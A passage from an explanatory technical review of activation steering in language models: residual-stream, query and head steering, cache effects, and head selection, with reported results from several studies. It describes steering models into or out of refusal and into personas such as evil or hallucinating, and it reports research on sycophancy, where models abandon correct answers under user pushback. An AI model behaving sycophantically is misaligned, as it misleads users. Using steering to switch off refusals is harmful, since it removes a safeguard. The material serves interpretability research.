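They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the next-word prediction. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Nearly all of the most important connections led into values, MLPs or the final step that converts the stream into word scores, rather than into queries or keys.

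These estimates rely on a gradient approximation. A second set of experiments gives more direct evidence, because the models generated full responses with one path blocked. To block the attention weights, Cheng and colleagues ran the model at each new word without steering, saved the weights from every layer, and made the steered model use them. They blocked the values in the same way. In two further experiments, they removed only the steering vector's direct contribution, either from the inputs to the values or from the inputs to the MLPs, and kept whatever earlier steered components had added to the stream.

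The table gives the resulting loss in steering performance, measured by the share of responses that complied, in percentage points. The range covers three models and two directions of steering.

| Path blocked | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| Values | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| Direct contribution to the values | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| Direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

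Without any blocking, steering moved the share by about 89 points on average, so roughly 90% of the effect remains when the attention weights are kept as they were without steering. The other three losses cannot be added up because they overlap: blocking one path also changes what the others receive. They are still large enough to show that both the values and the MLPs matter.

The experiment removes only the vector's direct influence on the attention weights. The saved weights come from an unsteered model processing the text generated so far, which includes words that steering produced, so attention can still respond to those words.

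The value identity helps explain how the vector can work without changing attention. Each head adds a multiple of $rW_vW_o$ to the stream, whatever the text. Cheng and colleagues converted these vectors into words by multiplying them by the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary. One of their Gemma steering vectors, which they had trained instead of computing as a mean difference, gave meaningless fragments when converted on its own. After multiplication by one head's value and output matrices, it gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". That head appears to translate the steering vector into a direction that affects the output more directly. Another important head in the same model worked against the steering by adding the opposite of a harm-related direction. The word lists are only suggestive evidence, because Cheng and colleagues selected the displayed words from each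 vector's top 20.

How the vector is computed seems to matter little. Cheng and colleagues trained two other vectors for the same layer in Gemma and Llama. The three vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but when their sets of important connections were compared, about 90% or more of the smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

### Which paths carry trained maths vectors

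Sinii and colleagues found a similar pattern near the end of the model, with a different kind of vector and a different task. A vector added after the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of particular words, because there are no attention or MLP layers left for it to affect. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such a vector raised mean accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%. It mostly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, gave about three quarters of that gain.

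The vector added one layer earlier reached 36.9% and had a single layer left to pass through. Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of that layer mattered by changing where the vector entered:

- Adding it after the whole layer gave an effect comparable to that of the last-layer vector.
- Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the gain.
- Adding it to the query, key or value projection of one head at a time had little effect, except in one value head, which closed the remaining gap.

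No single query or key projection made a noticeable difference. A shift to one head's values leaves the head as a fixed vector, so Sinii and colleagues reasoned that they should be able to get the same benefit without going through attention. They trained a new vector directly on the residual stream between attention and the MLP, and it reached 38.8%, slightly more than the original.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are less clear. The corresponding vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 20.1%. Adding it after attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single projection or whole head accounted for the rest. A new vector trained between attention and the MLP reached 19.9%, so a vector can achieve nearly the same accuracy without acting through the last layer's attention. The original vector may have worked differently, though, because training could have produced a different solution.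 Sinii and colleagues accept that several heads may contribute together, which tests of one head at a time would miss.

The single-projection tests also differ slightly from ordinary steering, because they add the vector at full size after normalisation. In ordinary steering, normalisation rescales the vector before it reaches a head, so a head's response in the test may be stronger or weaker than its normal contribution.

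### What this means for moving attention

For refusal, the frozen-attention experiment shows that steering the residual stream works mostly by means other than changing attention weights, even though those weights are sensitive to steering strength. The maths results suggest the same for the last layer of one model, and do so more weakly for the other model.

However, changing attention patterns can be enough to steer a model, as the DISCO-Q results on multiple-choice questions showed. A steering vector in the residual stream can act through several paths, and for refusal it seems to act mainly through the values and the MLPs.

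In refusal steering, the change in attention weights contributes little to the effect. If that change is also what harms utility, removing it should correct the harm without weakening the steering much. Cheng and colleagues measured refusal and compliance with attention frozen, but they didn't measure performance on unrelated tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether the change in attention weights causes the harm. If the harm comes through the values or the MLPs instead, it is harder to correct, because the steering effect uses the same paths.

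The findings of these two studies may not generalise far. Cheng and colleagues tested one behaviour in models of up to 8 billion parameters, steering each model only at the layer where it worked best, and did not examine in detail what the MLPs do with the vector. Sinii and colleagues located the paths only for vectors in the last two layers, where at most one later attention layer can act on them. They also trained their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them as a mean difference.

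The choice of behaviour may matter most. A model can begin a refusal with a few stock phrases, whatever the details of the request, so adding a fixed vector at every position could plausibly be enough to induce refusal. Choosing the true answer from a list requires information from particular tokens in the prompt, which a fixed vector can't supply. The frozen-attention experiment would be most informative on a task like this, where the change in attention weights might account for much more of the effect.

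## How steering spreads to later layers and later tokens

Residual-stream steering and head steering differ most in the layer where the steering vector is added. By the end of that layer, both have changed the residual stream, and every later component takes the changed stream as input.

### A head's output joins the residual stream

Suppose head-output steering adds $\lambda r^{(n)}$ to the output of head $n$, with $r^{(n)} = 0$ for the heads it leaves alone. The residual stream after attention becomes

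$$\tilde g_i = h_i + \sum_n \left(o_i^{(n)} + \lambda r^{(n)}\right) W_o^{(n)} = g_i + \lambda \sum_n r^{(n)} W_o^{(n)}$$

We would get exactly the same result by leaving the heads alone and adding the fixed vector $\sum_n r^{(n)} W_o^{(n)}$ to the stream just after attention, except in models such as Gemma 2 that normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream. ITI can steer heads in several layers, which is equivalent to adding one such vector in each of those layers. So any advantage Izawa and colleagues find in steering selected heads this way must come from which vectors those heads write, how large the vectors are and which layers they enter.

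Steering through a head restricts the direction of the vector added to the residual stream. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model that Li and colleagues steered, a head's output has 128 entries and the residual stream has 4,096. So one head can write only within a 128-dimensional subspace, and a random vector in the stream would have about 18% of its length in that subspace. The restriction loosens as we steer more heads, and all 32 heads in a layer can together write in almost any direction. Even with one head, the restriction helps only if the harmful directions lie outside that head's subspace, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that they do.

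ITI's vector is also likely to be smaller than CAA's, because ITI scales each shift to the activations of one head, while CAA's mean difference covers the whole stream. But size also depends on the chosen strength, and lowering $\lambda$ can make a CAA vector just as small.

Neither head-output steering nor CAA changes the attention weights of the layer it steers. If both steer the same layer, head-output steering also affects that layer's MLP, which CAA does not.

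### Why query steering has a limit

Query-space steering also amounts to adding a vector to the stream after attention:

$$\tilde g_i - g_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_j \left(\tilde\alpha_{ij} - \alpha_{ij}\right) v_j W_o$$

This vector depends on the text because it is built from the values of the tokens in the context. It also has a maximum size. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) point out in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* that changing the queries leaves each head's output in the convex hull of its values, the set of all their weighted averages. So however strong the steering, a head's output can't move further than the distance between its two most distant values.

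In the earlier example, the three tokens had attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose one entry of their value vectors is 2, 3 and 8, respectively. The head's output in that entry is about 2.8 without steering, 4.3 at strength 1 and 7.9 at strength 5. It cannot exceed 8 at any strength. If we instead add a vector with a 1 in that entry to the head's output, the result is 3.8 at strength 1, 7.8 at strength 5 and 102.8 at strength 100.

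Residual-stream steering has no such limit. Normalisation controls the size of the input to each later component, but the vector stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Attention-input steering has no such limit either, because it shifts the values as well as the queries.

However, a change of limited size can still do harm. A head that gives 98% of its attention to the wrong token still produces a weighted average of existing values, but it may have lost the one fact the model needed. The limit also applies only to the steered layer. Later layers work from the changed stream and can amplify a small change.

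### Measurements in later layers

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured how far the changes spread. Their main task was finding a path through a text maze of up to 10 by 10 cells. They first fine-tuned each model on the task to produce paths in the right format, then steered it towards a short path, a long path or a safe one that stays away from walls. A program checked whether the path was valid and met the target.

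Their own method steers queries with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each head's query as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The method then adjusts the features step by step towards their average in examples of the desired kind of path. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the adjustment depends on the text.

To compare sites, they intervened at layer 17, which is the layer they steer in Qwen3-4B, either in the queries or in the residual stream. They measured the relative change in activations at each later layer $\ell$, averaged over $T$ tokens:

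$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

Residual-stream steering produced a change roughly 10 to 100 times larger than query steering did, and this change persisted through the later layers. The change from query steering stayed small and varied slowly from layer to layer.

This fits the algebra but is weak evidence about which site is better. For a fixed vector in the residual stream, $\delta_\ell$ starts at about $\lambda\lVert r\rVert$ divided by the size of the stream, so it partly depends on the size of the vector the experimenter chose. The same numerical strength can produce a very different amount of steering when applied to the queries. Steering also works only if some change reaches the output.

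A second measurement is more useful because it includes how well the steering works. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69. As they increased the steering strength, residual-stream steering raised the divergence quickly and brought diminishing gains in task success. Query steering achieved comparable success with much lower divergence.

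They also compared several methods on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Site | Qwen score | Qwen divergence | Llama score | Llama divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 67.5% | 0 | 73.7% | 0 |
| ITI | Head outputs | 67.8% | 0.010 | 74.2% | 0.033 |
| CAA | Residual stream | 69.1% | 0.107 | 75.7% | 0.064 |
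| DISCO-Q | Queries | 70.8% | 0.031 | 78.7% | 0.082 |
| Optimised query steering | Queries | 74.1% | 0.002 | 79.3% | 0.001 |

ITI changed the output less than CAA did, but it also barely improved the score, so the smaller change may just reflect weak steering. DISCO-Q scored higher than CAA in both Qwen and Llama, but it changed the output less in Qwen and more in Llama. Adding a fixed vector to the queries therefore doesn't reliably change the output less than adding one to the residual stream.

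The last row shows a much larger difference. It reports a version of the paper's method without the sparse autoencoder, which steers the queries as DISCO-Q does but optimises the change for each text. Its divergence was about 13 times lower than DISCO-Q's in Qwen and about 63 times lower in Llama. The comparison includes no method that optimises changes to the residual stream, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from steering the queries.

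The maze results are also mixed. When steering towards safe paths, the sparse query method broke the rules of the maze less often than CAA in Qwen (20% of cases compared with 40%) but more often in Phi-3 Mini (52% compared with 39%). It also broke them more often than CAA in Llama, by a smaller margin. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas argue that query steering keeps the model within the set of valid paths, but in the comparison with CAA, only the Qwen results support this.

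### What stays in the cache

Steering also spreads to later tokens. A language model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed, at every layer, in a key-value cache. To process the 500th token, it computes one new query per head and compares it with the stored keys of the earlier tokens. It doesn't store old queries, because later tokens never use them.

If we add a vector to a token's residual stream after layer 15, the model computes that token's keys and values from layer 16 upwards using the steered stream, and these stay in the cache. Turning off the steering halfway through a conversation therefore doesn't remove its effect on the tokens already processed. Removing it would require running the model on the whole text again without steering.

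Query steering also has this problem, even though the model doesn't store queries. The change to the head's output enters the residual stream and alters the keys and values of every later layer. Head-output steering does the same. When query steering, head-output steering and CAA all act on layer 15, they leave the cache unchanged up to that layer and change it in the layers above, differing only in what they write there and how much.

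A steered token can receive the vector twice, once directly and once through the values of earlier steered tokens. The second contribution can grow as the response gets longer. Suppose CAA leaves a 200-token prompt unsteered, and a head in a later layer spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. At the 10th token of the response, about 5% of the head's attention goes to steered tokens. This share rises to 50% at the 200th token and 90% at the 1,800th.

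This growth levels off once nearly all of the attention goes to steered tokens, because further steered tokens then add almost nothing to the average shift in values. Accumulation in the cache alone therefore can't explain text that keeps getting worse indefinitely. Steering can also affect later tokens through the generated text. If it makes the model repeat itself, the repetition becomes part of the context and can encourage more repetition, even if we recompute the cache without the steering vector.

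### Long conversations

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how well steering persists over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered towards five concepts. After the first question, they asked 19 fixed follow-ups that required the model to remember the conversation. Another language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and was fluent. They tuned every steering method on the first turn only.

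The table gives the share of replies that passed on both counts.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |

Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering. Like CAA, it adds one vector to the residual stream at one layer, but it first filters out directions that the target concept shares with other concepts. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts activations in several layers.

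CAA lost almost three quarters of its initial success, mainly because the model fell into repetition loops. Xenos and colleagues describe this decline as happening under persistent caching, but the figures don't separate the effect of the steered keys and values from the effect of the repetitive text. Rerunning the same conversations with a cache recomputed from the text at each turn would help separate them.

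The other rows show that the cache can't be the whole explanation. The filtered vector also leaves altered keys and values behind, yet it lost only 13 percentage points. The system prompt lost 20 points without any change to the activations, so part of the decline probably comes from the conversation's length. CAA also started much lower, which suggests that its vector was already harming the replies before the cache held much steered text.

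The experiment covers one model and five concepts. It shows that residual-stream steering can remain coherent over a long conversation with a suitable vector. It doesn't include query-space or head-output steering, so it doesn't show whether steering the heads would work better.

### Steering only the prompt

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes editing the keys and values in the cache once, then letting the model generate without further intervention. The paper argues that intervening at every token takes a lot of computation and can make the output unstable.

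Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, get a similar effect by steering the residual stream at a few prompt tokens. In most of their tests with Gemma 2, they add a trained vector at one layer to the first two and last two prompt tokens, and add nothing to the response. Apart from its direct effect on the first response token, which is predicted at the last prompt token, the vector can influence the response only through the cached keys and values.

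Steering only the prompt matched or beat steering the whole sequence on AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. With the same training objective, prompt-only steering scored 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.05 in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.74 and 0.92 for full-sequence steering.

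The effect of steering depends on which prompt tokens receive the vector. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, steering every prompt token gave the strongest expression of the concept, at 1.58 out of 2, but an overall score of only 0.88. Steering four tokens lowered the concept score to 1.33 but raised the overall score to 1.16. Steering the words of the instruction probably makes it harder for the model to follow the instruction.

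Bao and colleagues compared how full-sequence and prompt-only steering affected attention in one example. They steered Gemma 2 2B towards mentioning dates and publication details, asked how to make a cake, and fixed the first words of the response to compare the same text. They added the vector after layer 10 and examined the eight heads in layer 11. With full-sequence steering, three heads almost stopped attending to the content of the question and attended mostly to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Prompt-only steering changed some weights around the steered tokens but kept the overall pattern.

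This is direct evidence that a residual-stream vector can cause the kind of attention rerouting that Luo and colleagues describe. Normalisation may help to explain it if the beginning token's residual stream is much larger than the other tokens', because its key would then change least. Bao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and we can't tell from one question in one model how common the effect is.

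They did measure utility more widely, using 50 concepts per model and a short version of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The next table gives accuracy and, for the same answers, a score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the model expressed the concept.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, full-sequence | Accuracy, prompt-only | Concept, full-sequence | Concept, prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
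| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 1.18 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

For the two Gemma models, the comparison is biased against full-sequence steering, because steering four tokens of a maths prompt about 1,000 tokens long affected the answers much less than steering the full sequence. In Qwen, however, both methods made the model express the concept equally strongly, and prompt-only steering preserved far more accuracy. Some of the measured loss in accuracy comes from answer format, because Bao and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model wrote code that would compute the right number instead of giving the number.

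Lowering the strength also recovers much of the accuracy. With full-sequence steering at half strength, Qwen solved 82.0% of the problems, slightly more than with prompt-only steering. But the weaker vector was easier to override. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, half-strength steering scored 0.15 overall, compared with 0.71 for prompt-only steering and 0.91 for full-sequence steering at full strength.

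Both versions add their vector to the residual stream at the same layer, so the site alone can't explain the difference in damage. The number and choice of steered tokens probably account for much of it, but the vectors also differ. Bao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each version, and the cosine similarities between the two were below 0.25. They also warn that an ordinary mean-difference vector can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, so these results don't show that CAA would stay as effective if used that way.

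## Steering a few selected heads

Adding a vector to a head's output has the same effect as adding the vector's projection to the residual stream just after attention. Researchers who pick a few heads to steer are therefore choosing what to add to the stream and in which layers. They usually rank the heads first, and the ranking methods measure different things.

### Choosing heads with probes

In 2023, Li and colleagues ranked heads for ITI with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one head's output $o$ and estimates the probability that an answer is true:

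$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot o}}$$

Li and colleagues paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers to get 5,918 examples. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each example, then trained one probe per head, fitting its weights $w$ on four fifths of the examples and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance (50%), while the best one, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%. They then steered the $K$ heads whose probes were most accurate. After trying a range of settings, they chose $K = 48$, under 5% of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA 7B, and a strength of 15.

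Probes were more useful for choosing heads than for choosing a direction. Steering the selected heads along the probe weights raised the combined score for true and informative answers from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering them along the mean difference between activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%.

Li and colleagues measured the side effects using cross-entropy, the model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary web text. Mean-difference steering raised it from 2.16 to 2.41. In Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36. Stronger steering also made LLaMA answer "I have no comment" more often. But LLaMA's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

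Steering whole heads worked better than steering individual entries chosen from across all the heads. Li and colleagues tested the second method by training one probe on all the heads together and steering the entries with the largest weights. They shifted the same number of entries as before, but the score reached only 39.2% and cross-entropy rose to 4.01. Steering every head also worked less well than steering 48.

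However, an accurate probe shows only that a head's output contains information about truth. Later layers may not use that information, in which case steering the head would have little effect.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the response

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, rank heads by what happens when they intervene on them. They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in verse. What is time?" and "Talk in prose. What is time?", and collect the model's response to each. They then run the model on the prose prompt but replace, or patch, one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt. The head's score is

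$$\log \pi(y_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(y_{\text{prose}})$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the patched model assigns to the whole response $y$. If patching one head gives log-probabilities of $-120$ for the verse response and $-80$ for the prose response, its score is $-40$. A head that gives $-110$ and $-82$ scores $-28$ and ranks higher. We could subtract the unpatched model's score to get the change that each head causes, but it is the same for every head, so the ranking would not change.

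The log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so the method can detect a quality such as verse that no single word expresses. But it is slow because it needs a separate run for every head. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried a gradient approximation that scores all heads at once, and a version that sets each head's output to zero instead of patching it.

They compared these rankings with ITI's probes and with random choice on three tasks: making the model refuse, be less sycophantic or write in verse. They used 50 prompt pairs per task and three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it the top mark for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table shows their results for mean-difference vectors, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task.

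| How they chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Patching | 51% |
| Gradient approximation of patching | 51% |
| Setting the head to zero | 41% |
| ITI's probes | 37% |
| At random | 32% |

The averages cover ten strengths and twelve numbers of heads, including many poor settings. They therefore show how well each ranking works across a range of settings rather than how well it works at its best. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination.

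Success with a chosen set of heads doesn't show that those heads are special. In Qwen1.5 14B, steering a random 3% of heads at high strength reduced sycophancy in every test case, and steering every head at a strength of 1 succeeded in 94% of cases for refusal, 100% for sycophancy and 94% for verse. The best results from steering up to 5% of heads chosen by patching were 90%, 100% and 80% respectively. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that selecting heads may be unnecessary for simple behaviours like these.

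The steering also transferred unevenly to new prompts from other datasets. Success rates fell to between 10% and 30% for sycophancy, and ranged from 40% to 80% for refusal and from 20% to 80% for verse. All the baselines are ways of choosing heads, so the results don't show whether heads are a better place to steer than the residual stream.

### Three heads for a persona

Izawa and colleagues did make that comparison. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). For each persona they used five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the persona and one for its opposite, combined with 20 questions. The steering vector is the mean difference in activations between the two sets of responses.

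They first used the usual method, adding the vector to the residual stream after a layer, and found that it could make the text incoherent. In one example, a Qwen model with a humorous system prompt explained how to recycle household items. Its coherence score fell from 78 out of 100 without steering to 46 at strength 1 and 2 at strength 2. At strength 2, much of the answer consisted of the word "like", but it still scored 69 for humour.

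MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% over the same range of strengths for every persona except hallucination. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell modestly, but only at strengths where coherence had already collapsed.

#### How they found the heads

To find the layer where the persona appears, Izawa and colleagues first computed a mean-difference vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer and compared the directions. In the residual stream, the direction changed sharply after the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed almost constant up to the last layer. Steering the attention output strengthened the persona substantially only at those layers, except for hallucination in Qwen, which it strengthened at layer 19. Steering MLP outputs had little effect at any layer.

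Within the chosen layer, they gave each head a contribution score. Let $r^{(n)}$ be the mean difference in the output of head $n$, so that $r^{(n)} W_o^{(n)}$ is what the head contributes to the residual stream. The score is the inner product of that contribution with the mean difference $r_a$ at the attention output:

$$s_n = \left(r^{(n)} W_o^{(n)}\right) \cdot r_a, \qquad r_a = \sum_m r^{(m)} W_o^{(m)}$$

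The scores in a layer add up to $r_a \cdot r_a$, the squared length of the whole vector, so dividing each score by this total gives the head's share. Suppose three heads contribute $(3, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Then $r_a = (3, 2)$ and the scores are 9, 5 and $-1$, or 69%, 38% and $-8\%$ of the total. The third head's score is negative because its contribution partly cancels those of the others.

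In each model, the same three heads scored highly for nearly every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, the heads were 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. Izawa and colleagues call these heads Style Modulation Heads. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each contribution, selected the same heads. The numbering is worth checking before repeating the experiment, because the settings for Llama list both a head 0 and a head 32 in a layer with 32 heads.

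Like a probe, the contribution score involves no intervention, so it needs a causal test. Steering the high-scoring heads one at a time strengthened every persona, though the most effective head varied. Izawa and colleagues also ran Qwen with persona prompts and set heads to zero. Removing the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one layer after another, sharply reduced the persona score. Removing random heads or the high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 did not. Coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable throughout, and IFEval scores did not fall when only the heads in layer 20 were removed. Llama behaved similarly.

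These tests support a causal role for the three heads, but Izawa and colleagues make the stronger claim that the heads govern the persona independently. The ablation removed heads from three layers, which suggests that the persona also depends on heads outside the chosen layer.

#### Persona against coherence at five sites

Izawa and colleagues then compared five ways of steering in the same layer:

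- adding a vector to the residual stream after the MLP
- adding a vector to the residual stream after attention
- adding a vector to the attention output
- steering the three heads
- steering the three heads together with one or two heads that work against them.

They used each method both to elicit a persona from a model with a neutral prompt and to suppress one that the prompt had asked for. They scored each method by how strong a persona it could reach while the text remained coherent. Let $t(c)$ be the highest persona score at any tested strength that keeps coherence at $c$ or above. The overall score is its average over coherence levels from 80 upwards:

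$$\frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80} \int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\, dc$$

The upper limit $c_{\max}$ is a coherence level that all five methods can reach. For suppression, a higher score means less of the persona.

Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For eliciting humour in Qwen, it scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for steering the residual stream after attention and 17.8 for steering it after the MLP. The three exceptions in Llama were eliciting the safety-related personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), where steering the residual stream after attention scored best and steering the heads came second.

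Izawa and colleagues also report a stricter version of the score. The next table averages it over the six personas.

| Site | Qwen, elicit | Qwen, suppress | Llama, elicit | Llama, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 24 | 72 | 25 | 49 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29 | 79 | 31 | 63 |
| Attention output | 31 | 76 | 25 | 71 |
| Three heads | 39 | 88 | 36 | 92 |

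Steering the heads gives the highest average in every column, with the largest gap for suppression in Llama, but the traits on which another method does better vary by column. On the stricter score, steering the heads works best for evil and sycophancy in Llama but not for the "loser" persona. No method did well at making either model evil while keeping it coherent, and the best stricter score for eliciting evil was 6.1 out of 100.

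To check the coherence scores, three people compared pairs of answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91.7% of cases, but every pair had one answer that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. The check didn't cover the finer distinctions among answers that score 80 or more, which the comparison of sites depends on.

The results for utility are more mixed. Steering the heads also did the least damage to MMLU, IFEval and perplexity when the goal was to suppress a persona or elicit a harmless one. When the goal was to elicit a safety-related persona, it still did best on perplexity, but adding a vector to the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. So a method that keeps text coherent doesn't necessarily preserve other abilities. Izawa and colleagues suggest this happens because harmful behaviour involves circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning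 and following instructions.

Larger models had similar heads, but in more layers. In Gemma 3 12B, steering the attention output was effective at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was effective at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the persona. The contribution score was also less reliable there for identifying which heads would respond to steering. Izawa and colleagues suggest that increasing model size spreads the function more widely, but these models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture. The five-way comparison was not repeated on the larger models, so it is unclear whether steering a few heads would still be enough.

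### A cleaner vector or fewer disturbed components

Izawa and colleagues attribute their result to noise in the steering vector. The residual stream holds the output of all earlier layers, including information about facts, places and times, and they argue that steering there amplifies content unrelated to the persona. Another possibility is that steering three heads does less damage because it disturbs fewer parts of the model. The five-way comparison lets us separate these explanations because several of the sites it compares are the same place.

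Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 do not normalise the attention output, so steering the attention output or the three heads amounts to adding a vector to the stream after attention. All three methods add their vector at the same point and at the same response tokens. The vector then passes through the same MLP and later layers in each case, so any difference between the results must come from the vectors themselves.

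Steering after the MLP leaves that layer's MLP undisturbed, so it affects one component fewer than the other methods. Yet on the stricter score, it did worse than steering the stream after attention in 21 of 24 conditions. Disturbing fewer components is therefore not enough to produce a better result. The vectors differ here too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the MLP.

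The evidence therefore favours an explanation based on the vector, but one slightly different from Izawa and colleagues' explanation. If earlier layers were the main source of harmful content, the attention-output vector, which leaves that content out, should outperform the vector from the stream after attention. On the stricter score, it did so in 12 of the 24 conditions. Dropping the other heads in the same layer improved results more consistently, with the three-head vector outperforming the attention-output vector in 22 of 24.

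Computing the vector as a mean difference also limits how much unrelated content it can contain. The same questions appear with both kinds of system prompt, so information about the question should largely cancel. The vector keeps whatever differs between the two sets of responses, including features such as length or punctuation that may not be part of the persona. The heads outside the selected three may contribute more of these features than of the persona itself.

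The results with opposing heads fit this account. These heads cancel part of the persona and may add unrelated content, so the vector needs a higher strength to produce the same persona. Including them lowered the stricter score in all 24 conditions.

The length of the vectors may also have affected the comparison. Izawa and colleagues tested every method at the same strengths from 0.5 to 10, plus a few higher ones for the heads. Persona scores rose more gradually when they steered heads, so more of the tested strengths probably fell in the useful range. With a longer vector, the effect may be too weak at one strength and make the output incoherent at the next, so the test would miss the best setting between them. A finer search with vectors rescaled to the same length would show how much of the heads' advantage remains.

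The same caution applies to how they located the layer. They used the same multiplier for every sublayer, although a sublayer that contributes more of the persona gives a longer vector. The test shows that layer 20 in Qwen is a good place to record a vector. To find out whether it is also a good place to add one, we would need to add the same vector at several layers.

The best vector in the study is therefore a residual-stream vector, and it changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs of later layers just as the worse vectors do. Selecting heads splits the attention-output vector in two by an explicit rule and keeps only the part from the three heads. This almost fully corrects the loss of coherence, but the MMLU and IFEval results for harmful personas show that it doesn't remove everything that harms utility. The contribution score measures how much a head adds to the persona, and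 a head could score highly while also doing damage. Excluding such heads would require ranking heads by risk as well.

### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream for sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared attention heads with MLP outputs and the residual stream. They studied cases where a model answers a question correctly, is told "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and switches to a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons this way. They tested Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA and used another language model to grade the answers.

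Like Li and colleagues, they trained linear probes, but to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and probes on MLP outputs reached 97.3%. Among the probes on attention heads, only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers had high accuracy. Unlike Li and colleagues, they used the probe weights as the steering direction. They also tried random directions and a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful.

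| Method | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Gemma, accuracy after challenge | Llama, sycophancy rate | Llama, accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Selected heads | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| MLP output | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
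| Random direction in MLP output | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |

Steering the heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate in both models, and accuracy before the challenge stayed within about two and a half points of the original. In Llama, steering the MLP or the residual stream worked no better than adding a random vector.

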